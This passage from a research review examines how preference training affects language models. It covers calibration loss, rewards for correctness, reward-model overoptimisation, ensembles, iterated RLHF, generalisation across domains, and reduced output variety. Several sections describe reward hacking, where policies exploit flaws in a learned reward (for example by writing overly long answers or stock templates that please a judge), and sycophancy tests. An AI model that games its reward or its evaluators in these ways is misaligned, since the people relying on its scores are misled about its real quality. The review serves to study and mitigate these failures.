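### Confidence before and after training

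A model that makes as many mistakes as before could still be more useful if its confidence warned people about them. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measure the mismatch by sorting answers into 20 bins by confidence:

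$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{20} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big)^2}$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf_b is the model's average confidence across all answers in the bin. A model that is always 99% confident but right 70% of the time has a calibration error of 0.29.

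According to Matta and colleagues, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 found that the model was less well calibrated after RLHF than before. The report made this loss of calibration a standard worry about preference training.

The formula for the optimal policy suggests why this can happen. Suppose a model gives its top answer to a certain kind of question a probability of 70%, and that answer is right 70% of the time. The reward model scores it only 0.2 points higher than the alternative. With a KL penalty weight of 0.05, the odds of the top answer rise by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, and its probability goes from 70% to 99%. The answer is still right 70% of the time. Training has turned the probability from a forecast of which text comes next into something closer to a decision about what to say.

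Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with Nemotron, a variant with further preference training, on 200 short factual questions. They drew 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. Nemotron was slightly better calibrated, with an error of 0.325 compared with Llama's 0.365. But its discrimination was lower, at 0.498 compared with 0.591. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help to tell them apart.

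Calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. A model that is right on 30% of questions and reports 30% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't use its confidence to tell its correct answers from its mistakes. For someone deciding which answers to check, the fall in discrimination matters more than the small improvement in calibration.

The preference-trained model's confidence was also less consistent on two-step questions. Confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second, given that the first is correct. The preference-trained model's average departure from this rule was 15% larger.

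This comparison is weak evidence. It covers one pair of models and 200 questions, and gives no margin of error for discrimination, which was only a little above chance to start with. It is also unclear which model the "before" figures describe. The paper's appendix gives the same two values, 0.365 and 0.591, for Llama-3.3-70B-instruct, and doesn't list Llama-3.1-70B among the models tested. An "instruct" model has already been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison may be between two heavily trained models.

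Users also don't normally see how much a model's answers agree with each other. In a larger test with a different model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Matta and colleagues asked the model to state the probability that its answer was right. The stated probability was nearly always close to 100%, and its calibration error was 0.778, compared with 0.251 for agreement between answers. They didn't test a version of the model from before preference training, so the results can't show where the overconfidence came from. But they do show that a result about one measure of confidence may not apply to another.

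### Rewarding right answers directly

If preference training fails to improve correctness, the cause could be the human judgements or reinforcement learning itself. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues separated the two by keeping the algorithm and changing the reward. They rewarded models only for correct answers in the reading task and for programs that passed every test in the programming task. Correctness rose in both tasks, and false positives increased much less than with the original rewards. In the reading task, the models' arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, because the reward did not depend on the quality of the argument.

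*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested a correctness reward on a much larger scale. The researchers told models to answer short factual questions without reasoning or looking anything up. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference and gave a reward only if the two meant the same thing. The researchers removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training data, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising answers during training.

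The table shows the percentage of right answers on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 |
| DPO on fixed pairs of answers | 30.5 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own right answers | 36.7 | 25.3 | 27.0 |
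| Reinforcement learning, reward for the exact wording | 32.1 | 24.2 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the right meaning | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 |

The last row used GRPO, an algorithm that draws several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. PPO did about as well. Reinforcement learning can therefore make answers considerably more accurate when the reward tracks correctness. Larger models improved too. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 34.6% to 49.6%.

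No human preferences went into this reward, so the result isn't evidence that they make models more accurate. But it does bear on a common proposal from supporters of preference feedback, which is to label pairs of answers for factual accuracy instead of general appeal. The closest comparison in the table is DPO, which learned from a fixed set of pairs, presumably a right answer against a wrong one. It gained at most 1.5 percentage points. Better labels may not help much if the pairs stay the same while the model changes. These were one-line answers to trivia questions, though, and pairs of longer answers could teach a model more. Wu and colleagues, for instance, reduced factual errors in paragraph-length answers with a reward for each sentence.

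A training signal can also fail by being too strict. The reward for exact wording never rewarded a wrong answer, but it rejected right answers that used different words, and the models learned little from the few answers it accepted.

Most of the improvement came from making it easier for the models to produce facts they had already learned. Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from the original model and counted how many were right. When the model's usual answer was wrong but 9 to 16 of the 128 were right, training corrected the usual answer about 52% of the time. When none of the 128 was right, training corrected it only 6–13% of the time. After training, one or two attempts succeeded about as often as 16 or 32 had before, but with 256 attempts the original model did nearly as well as the trained one. This fits Korbak and colleagues' account, in which training reweights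 outputs the model could already produce.

It also fits the results on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions and the one test where training didn't help. The original models were right only 4–5% of the time, and none improved by as much as one percentage point.

The most helpful training questions were those the original model had failed in all 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full improvement. During training, the models occasionally answered one of these questions correctly, and the reward made that answer more likely next time.

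Learning from such rare successes requires a judge who almost never accepts a wrong answer. If a model gives the right answer once in 200 attempts, a judge who recognises it but also accepts 5% of wrong answers will reward about ten wrong answers for every right one. In a check of 200 outputs, Yang and colleagues found that their automatic judge never accepted an answer that human annotators rejected. Its agreement with the annotators rose from 89% before training to 95% after, so the models had not learned to fool it. The evaluators in Wen's reading task accepted more than 40% of wrong answers even before training.

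Unlike those evaluators, the automatic judge could compare each answer with a reference. Many of the tasks that people give to a chat assistant have no reference answer. Developers who want to reward correctness on those tasks must give their judges some other way to check answers, such as the source text, a search engine or more time.

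## How far can a learned reward be optimised before quality falls?

A policy could learn the wrong thing even if judges never made a mistake, because the reward model predicts their choices best for text similar to what they compared. Optimisation moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, and outputs with unusually high scores tend to be unlike anything the judges compared.

A length bias like that of the 2020 reward models can do more damage there. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report seeing policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

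Testing a reward model on held-out pairs doesn't reveal the problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seeds. On pairs of Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models agreed with people 71.4% of the time on average, and this rate varied by less than a percentage point between models. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Training on the same comparisons had led the models to rank typical summaries similarly, but not to agree on which was best.

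### A large reward model in place of people

The 2020 summarisation project had shown the learned reward rising while labellers' approval fell. Measuring this relationship precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. Their experiments defined true quality as this model's score.

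The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's outputs.

In one example, the policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it gave the highest score to a sentence about tornadoes. That score was almost four times the sponge's, but the sentence's gold score was below the policy's average. Results for single questions are noisy, and among 30,000 answers the proxy's highest-scoring one was about potholes and had a higher gold score than the sponge. Averaged over many questions, the results followed smooth curves.

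### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold reward was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α controls the early gains and β how strongly the curve bends down. Each method has its own values of α and β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

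In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see why, let u be the share of the policy's outputs that score below the chosen one. For a single random output, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Taking the best of n makes each value n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The KL divergence is the average, over the chosen outputs, of the logarithm of that ratio, which is log n + (n − 1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula assumes that no two outputs tie, but a language model can write the same answer twice, so Eisenstein and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

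As an illustration, take best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples, n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, which is 2 here. It returns to zero at d = α/β, or 4, where picking the best of 24 million samples is no better than taking the first.

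With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope becomes infinite. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both. The two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

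Larger proxy models had a smaller β with both methods. In reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so the smaller β moved the peak to a larger d. If α is 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.4 to 1.8.

More comparisons also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons once gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, and repeating them four times gave 0.684, whereas 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The size of the policy made little difference to over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

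Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to the proxy's mistakes on unfamiliar outputs, because random error in the proxy can't explain it. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then outputs that score one point higher are half a point better on average. Selecting for higher scores would therefore keep raising average quality.

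The experiment leaves out bias in human judges, since the gold model's scores count as correct by definition. The gold and proxy models share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The gap between a reward model and real people could therefore be wider than the gap between these two models.

### Keeping the policy close to its start

The usual remedy is a KL penalty. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, the penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance from it, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

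*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up with open models and, in some runs, flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With these noisy labels and a single reward model, a penalty weight of 0.2 prevented the decline but left the final policy noticeably worse than it could have been.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that, with DPO and similar methods, quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

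### Asking several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data with different random seeds, and tried three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The third is

$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

Suppose four reward models score an answer at 0 and a fifth, faulty model scores it at 5, while all five score a second answer at 1. Both answers have a mean score of 1. The first answer's lowest score is 0 and the second's is 1. With λ at 0.5, their penalised scores are −1 and 1, so the second answer ranks higher under both cautious rules.

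Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation under either cautious rule in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Reinforcement learning still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce quality. A single reward model had needed a weight twenty times larger. The gains also added to those from using larger reward models.

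Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences. Their ensembles beat single reward models, especially when the members had different pretraining seeds, but sometimes all the members made the same mistake. Summarisers trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote too much, and chat assistants overused stock formats. Averaging the members' scores or taking the lowest can't correct an error that every member shares. Randomly flipped labels create errors that differ between models, which may be why ensembles looked stronger in the experiments with simulated judges.

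Ensembles with different pretraining also take a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a design that needs less, one reward model with three separate final layers, and found gold scores similar to those of three full models. Because the three layers share the rest of the model, they seem even more likely to make the same errors.

### Collecting new comparisons

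A more direct remedy, which both OpenAI summarisation projects used, is to retrain the reward model on judgements of the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of splitting the same total distance d into k rounds:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain from a single round peaks at 1.8. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give a gain of 3.0, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add together. The researchers say these assumptions can hold only up to some number of rounds.

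*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained in every version. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original supervised model was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

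These rounds were cheap because a model supplied the labels. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that the same procedure is effective but slow and expensive when people supply them.

### Discounting doubtful updates

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method that needs no extra reward models or new labels. It starts from a variant of GRPO in which an output's advantage is its reward minus the average for its group. Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign can reinforce an output that training should discourage.

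The method estimates how easily each sign could flip. A reward model's final layer multiplies a list of internal features, h, by a list of weights and adds up the results. The smallest change in those weights that could flip the sign for output j is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

where A_j is the advantage and h̄ is the group's average features. Training then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Take two outputs that both have an advantage of 0.5, at distances of 1 and 5 from the average features. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε at 0.2, the first keeps 60% of its advantage, while the second gets a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely instead of more.

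The table shows the percentage of cases in which a larger judge model preferred the trained policy's output to a reference response. AlpacaFarm is a collection of general instructions.

| Training | Reddit, Pythia 1B | Reddit, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
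| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Discounting doubtful signs | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary reinforcement learning made both policies worse than they had been after supervised fine-tuning, and the new method avoided this. Its gains were largest with small reward models and few comparisons. The new method brought no improvement on Reddit summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, where a rival method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%.

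In the Pythia 1B runs, the proxy's agreement with the gold model fell towards chance (50%) as ordinary training moved the policy away from its starting point. With the new method, agreement stayed around 60%. But when the researchers reduced the KL penalty weight to 0.001, quality collapsed under both methods. They also used gold-model results to choose every method's settings, so a developer would need a trustworthy judge to tune a method the same way.

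### Larger reward models and more data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the true quality of outputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs and provide no information about the rest. The best of many random draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

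They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M at every proxy size. If reward were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but M and its square root fitted much worse.

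The same analysis suggests letting K grow with log M. In best-of-n sampling, ten times as many comparisons would then allow roughly ten times as many samples. A KL limit that suits one dataset may therefore be too loose for a smaller one and needlessly strict for a larger one.

Larger reward models seem to delay over-optimisation and raise peak quality, but not prevent over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining still gave their highest scores to different outputs at 3 billion parameters, as they had at 220 million. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under methods such as DPO. Gao's, Eisenstein's and Aouad's teams optimised against reward models of at most 4 billion parameters, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested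 their law with human judges or a trained policy.

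## Do the gains hold on new kinds of input?

A policy can do badly because of over-optimisation, even on the kind of prompt it trained on, or because the prompts change. The 2020 summarisation models still performed well when moved from Reddit posts to news, but the project tested only that shift. Later studies have tested other shifts and compared more training methods.

Most of these studies report a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's output over a reference answer to the same prompt. The generalisation gap is the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on new ones, so a model that wins 60% of the time on Reddit posts and 40% on news has a gap of 20 percentage points.

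A small gap isn't necessarily good, since a model that wins 10% of the time everywhere has no gap. The reference answers may also be better in one dataset than in another, which changes the gap even if the model performs equally well on both. Comparing different models' win rates on the same new inputs is usually more informative.

### Three ways of using the same data

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the Reddit posts and human comparisons from the 2020 project. They compared a supervised model, a version of it trained further with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling, which uses the reward model only to choose among the supervised model's summaries.

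GPT-4 judged the summaries. Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both Reddit posts and news articles, followed by PPO and then the supervised model. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. On this evidence, preference training improved news summaries but didn't make the model less sensitive to the change of domain.

The reward model was nearly as accurate on news as on Reddit posts, agreeing with human judges on 71.6% of news pairs and 75.8% of Reddit pairs. The judges also agreed with one another less often on news. Best-of-16's performance dropped about as much on news as the supervised model's, so Kirk and colleagues conclude that this drop came from the model that writes the summaries, not the reward model that chooses between them.

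A check with human judges casts some doubt on PPO's advantage on news. On a sample of 25 articles, people gave the PPO policy and the supervised model the same win rate, 30%. GPT-4 gave the PPO policy 24% and the supervised model 8%. The sample is too small to rule out a real advantage, but GPT-4 may have underrated the supervised model's news summaries.

The second task was following general instructions. The researchers tested existing models from the AlpacaFarm project on new instructions of the same kind as in training, on AlpacaEval, which mixes instructions from other sources, and on instructions that asked for several steps in a row. PPO did best on all three, ahead of best-of-16 and the supervised model. The gap between results on the same kind of instructions and results on AlpacaEval was about equal for all three methods, but PPO's gap was much smaller on the multi-step instructions,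 the hardest shift.

Preference training may therefore help most when new inputs differ a lot from the training data. But only one test supports this, and the multi-step instructions were harder as well as different.

### Five preference methods

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with five preference methods on two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Three of the methods, DPO, KTO and ORPO, are offline, meaning they learn from a fixed set of outputs. KTO learns from single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable. ORPO imitates the chosen output and penalises the rejected one, without using a starting model for comparison. The other two, PPO and GRPO, are online, meaning they learn from outputs the policy generates during training.

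In the summarisation test, the models were trained on Reddit data and then summarised news. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared their summaries with human-written ones. These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B when fine-tuned only on Reddit data.

| Training | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
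| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| Then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| Then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| Then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO all won between 58% and 60% of the time on news, about 22 to 24 points more than supervised fine-tuning alone. These win rates don't fit Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that offline methods specialise too much in the source domain and transfer badly, although the gaps do. DPO has a large gap because it improved even more on Reddit. PPO has a negative gap partly because its Reddit win rate fell by 15 points, which the researchers attribute in part to PPO's known instability.

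Four of the five methods therefore improved the news summaries considerably without any news data, while ORPO made little difference. It is harder to say which of the four transfers best, because the paper's main text and appendix give different values for DPO's learning rate and PPO's KL penalty, so we can't tell how strongly each method optimised the policy.

Win rates also measure judged quality, not accuracy. The judge was told to pick the summary that better covered the important points, precisely and concisely. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, 2026) tested factuality separately. They trained a LLaMA model to follow instructions, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks, including Reddit summarisation, where an automatic classifier checked the summaries for unsupported claims. On other tasks, a larger model judged whether each answer was at least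 as factual as the reference.

All the methods did about equally well on familiar instructions. On unfamiliar tasks, DPO and KTO stayed the most factual and supervised fine-tuning did worst. This is some evidence that the benefit of preference training on new inputs goes beyond style, though the scores come from automatic judges. When people checked the larger judge, they agreed with its factuality verdicts 77.6% of the time.

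### Adding examples from the new domain

Developers often have examples of the kind of input a model will receive, but no human preferences for it. Karouzos and colleagues tried two ways of using such examples, one of which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written news summaries. With this fine-tuning alone, Llama's win rate on news was 54.9%, or 57.3% when the training data also included Reddit summaries. Preference training on Reddit data alone had done about as well.

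The other way was pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model supplies the training data. The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter "teacher", Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write up to three summaries of each news article. They labelled every one as better than the human-written summary without asking anyone to compare the two. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's summaries raised the news win rate to 83.4%. A tenth of the data worked just as well (83.7%).

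Adding preference training on these synthetic pairs didn't improve the news win rate further. It was 83.0% with KTO, 82.4% with ORPO and 78.5% with DPO. The 83.4% therefore came from imitating a stronger model. That fine-tuning used no human preferences, though the teacher had itself been through preference training.

The researchers also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts, to see whether the improvement came from the teacher's writing or from the news articles. These are the win rates on news articles after supervised fine-tuning on each kind of summary.

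| Who wrote the summaries | Summaries of Reddit posts | Summaries of news |
|---|---|---|
| People | 36.1% | 54.9% |
| The teacher model | 44.2% | 83.4% |

They conclude that most of the benefit came from using the right domain. But the two changes worked much better together than separately. Switching to news alone added 19 points, switching to the teacher alone added 8, and doing both added 47.

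The judge, GPT-5-nano, is a serious concern. In a sample of 200 pairs, it chose the teacher's news summaries over the human-written ones 96.5% of the time. A model that learns to write like the teacher will therefore score well with this judge, whether or not readers would prefer its summaries. The human-written news summaries are also a weak baseline, as the 2020 project found.

Karouzos and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano's verdicts with people's only on question answering. Its verdicts matched those of individual annotators between 62% and 80% of the time, similar to the annotators' average agreement with one another (69% on engineering questions and 77% on cooking questions). A similar check on summaries would make their news results more convincing.

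### From engineering to cooking, and from cybercrime to violence

In the question-answering test, models learned from answers on a Reddit forum for engineers and then answered questions from a cooking forum. The change of forum hardly mattered. Even the base Llama model had a higher win rate on cooking (61%) than on engineering (55%), and most methods stayed close to those levels.

The judge may have missed some of the damage because it accepted overly technical answers as helpful. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, for example, a model trained on the engineering forum explained that they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. Karouzos and colleagues then told the judge to mark down language too technical for a cooking forum. The win rate of a DPO model trained only on engineering answers fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while the win rate of a model trained on the teacher's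 cooking answers rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. The new instructions were designed to detect overly technical language, so a difference of a few points suggests that the problem was fairly mild.

A third test trained models to respond safely to requests about cybercrime, then gave them requests about violence and physical harm. An automatic moderation system checked the responses. The model trained with GRPO, using a reward model trained on the cybercrime data, scored only 43.9% for safety on cybercrime, so it had learned little safe behaviour that could transfer to violence, where it scored 39.5%.

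KTO is a better test of transfer because it did teach OLMo to respond more safely. OLMo's safety score after KTO was 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence, the new category, so the improvement held. Fine-tuning OLMo on the teacher's safe responses worked better, with a score of 95.6% on violence, but then adding DPO on the same synthetic data lowered that score to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO didn't have this effect, so further preference training can undo good behaviour, depending on the method.

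### Less varied outputs

Win rates are usually based on one output per prompt, so they can't reveal whether a model would write much the same thing every time. To measure this, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. They counted how many different word sequences the summaries contained, adjusting for length, and measured how similar the summaries were in meaning:

$$\text{variety of meaning} = 1 - \text{average similarity between pairs of outputs}$$

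A score of 0 means that all the outputs have practically the same meaning. The PPO policy's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the supervised model's on both measures. There was no meaningful difference between the two models on a third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another.

The researchers also compared one summary from each of many posts. The PPO policy was again less varied, but only slightly, and some of its summaries of unrelated posts resembled one another. Best-of-16 was at least as varied as the supervised model on this test, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety.

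A stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, although it should in theory preserve variety. The researchers found no meaningful differences in variety for instruction following, possibly because their measures suit short texts better.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found the same loss on Reddit summaries with four other base models. PPO reduced the length-adjusted count of different word sequences by 10% to 20%.

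They then added a reward for novelty. A small network predicts how the next token will change a language model's internal representation of the text, and the policy gets a bonus when that prediction is poor. The policy gets no bonus when it chooses its most probable token. As training makes a choice familiar, the predictions improve and the bonus shrinks.

This recovered 13% to 55% of the lost variety in word sequences without lowering the reward model's scores. But Sun and colleagues had trained the policies with that same reward model, so its scores are weak evidence that quality did not fall.

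### How high win rates came with repetitive summaries

Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of Llama-3.1-8B's news summaries in the same way, with 16 per article. Pseudo-labelling, which had produced the highest win rates, reduced variety the most.

| Method | Word sequences, Reddit data | Meaning, Reddit data | Word sequences, teacher's news data | Meaning, teacher's news data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
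| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| GRPO | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| PPO | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

With Reddit data, every preference method reduced variety compared with supervised fine-tuning, and PPO reduced it most. With the teacher's data, supervised fine-tuning alone brought variety of meaning down to 0.07. This loss came from imitating a single model with a limited range of styles, whereas the human-written summaries came from many people with different habits.

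The students picked up the teacher's stock phrases. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began "The article discusses", then described what the author or the article did next. This pattern appeared in about 10% of the students' summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, but in only 0.2% of the human-written ones. Each summary was fluent, and a judge who reads them one at a time can't notice the repetition. If the judge likes the template, repeating it raises the win rate.

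Some of this loss may be harmless. Sixteen summaries of one article should mean much the same thing if they are all correct, and the researchers consider consistency desirable in news summaries. But a story-writing assistant is much less useful if it keeps producing the same story.

The variety of a model's outputs also affects how well it handles unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model answers a new kind of question well 20% of the time. If five attempts at a question succeed or fail independently, at least one will be good 67% of the time. If all five answers are nearly identical, the chance stays at 20%. Developers who select the best of several outputs, or who train on a model's occasional successes, depend on those outputs being different. When a model repeats itself, agreement between its answers is also a less useful measure of confidence.

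### Variety among the good outputs

Varied outputs are only useful if enough of them are good. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore propose counting only outputs that meet a minimum standard:

$$\text{effective variety} = \frac{\text{number of different valid outputs}}{\text{number of outputs}}$$

They tested this on 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which specified the form of the input but not what the program should do with it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical results on all the inputs, even if their code differed.

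For example, suppose that 8 of a model's 20 programs run before preference training, and all 8 do different things. After training, 18 run, but they do only 12 different things. The working programs have become more repetitive, but effective variety has risen from 0.4 (8 of 20) to 0.6 (12 of 20). Shypula and colleagues found this pattern when they compared preference-tuned models with base and supervised models. The preference-tuned models' valid programs were less varied, but they produced so many more valid programs that their effective variety was higher.

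The preference-tuned models also had greater effective variety on 100 creative writing prompts, where a language model judged both the quality of the stories and how similar they were. Unlike the programming result, this one depends on the language model's judgments. But the programming test sets a low standard, because a program can run without errors and still do nothing useful. The pairwise version of the measure is also generous, since it counts a working program and a broken one as different.

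These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues. Preference training can make a model's outputs more alike while giving users more good ones to choose from, especially if the supervised model often fails. If the supervised model already writes acceptable outputs most of the time, preference training has fewer failures to fix, and the loss of variety is more likely to leave users worse off.

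### When someone alters the input

Moving from Reddit to news changes the input's subject, style and length at once. A model that does well on news could still fail a narrower test, such as a reworded question or an added irrelevant sentence.

Sycophancy tests provide some evidence, because a user's mistaken opinion or unsupported objection shouldn't change a factual answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports two such tests, in which preference training had no consistent effect. But a model that resists pressure from a user might still change its answer after a neutral rewording or a deliberate attack.

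## Do human signals make models easier to understand?

If people knew what a model relied on, they could often predict which changes to its input would make it fail. Developers may want to see what their preference data reward before training on them. Readers may want to check an answer, or to get an accurate explanation of what produced it. Achieving one of these goals doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a reader can verify a proof without knowing how the model found it.

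### Finding out what preference data reward

A reward model returns only a number, so *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to list the qualities that people favoured when making the choices in a dataset. The method finds these features in the data, whereas Sharma and colleagues had to start with 23 features when they analysed hh-rlhf.

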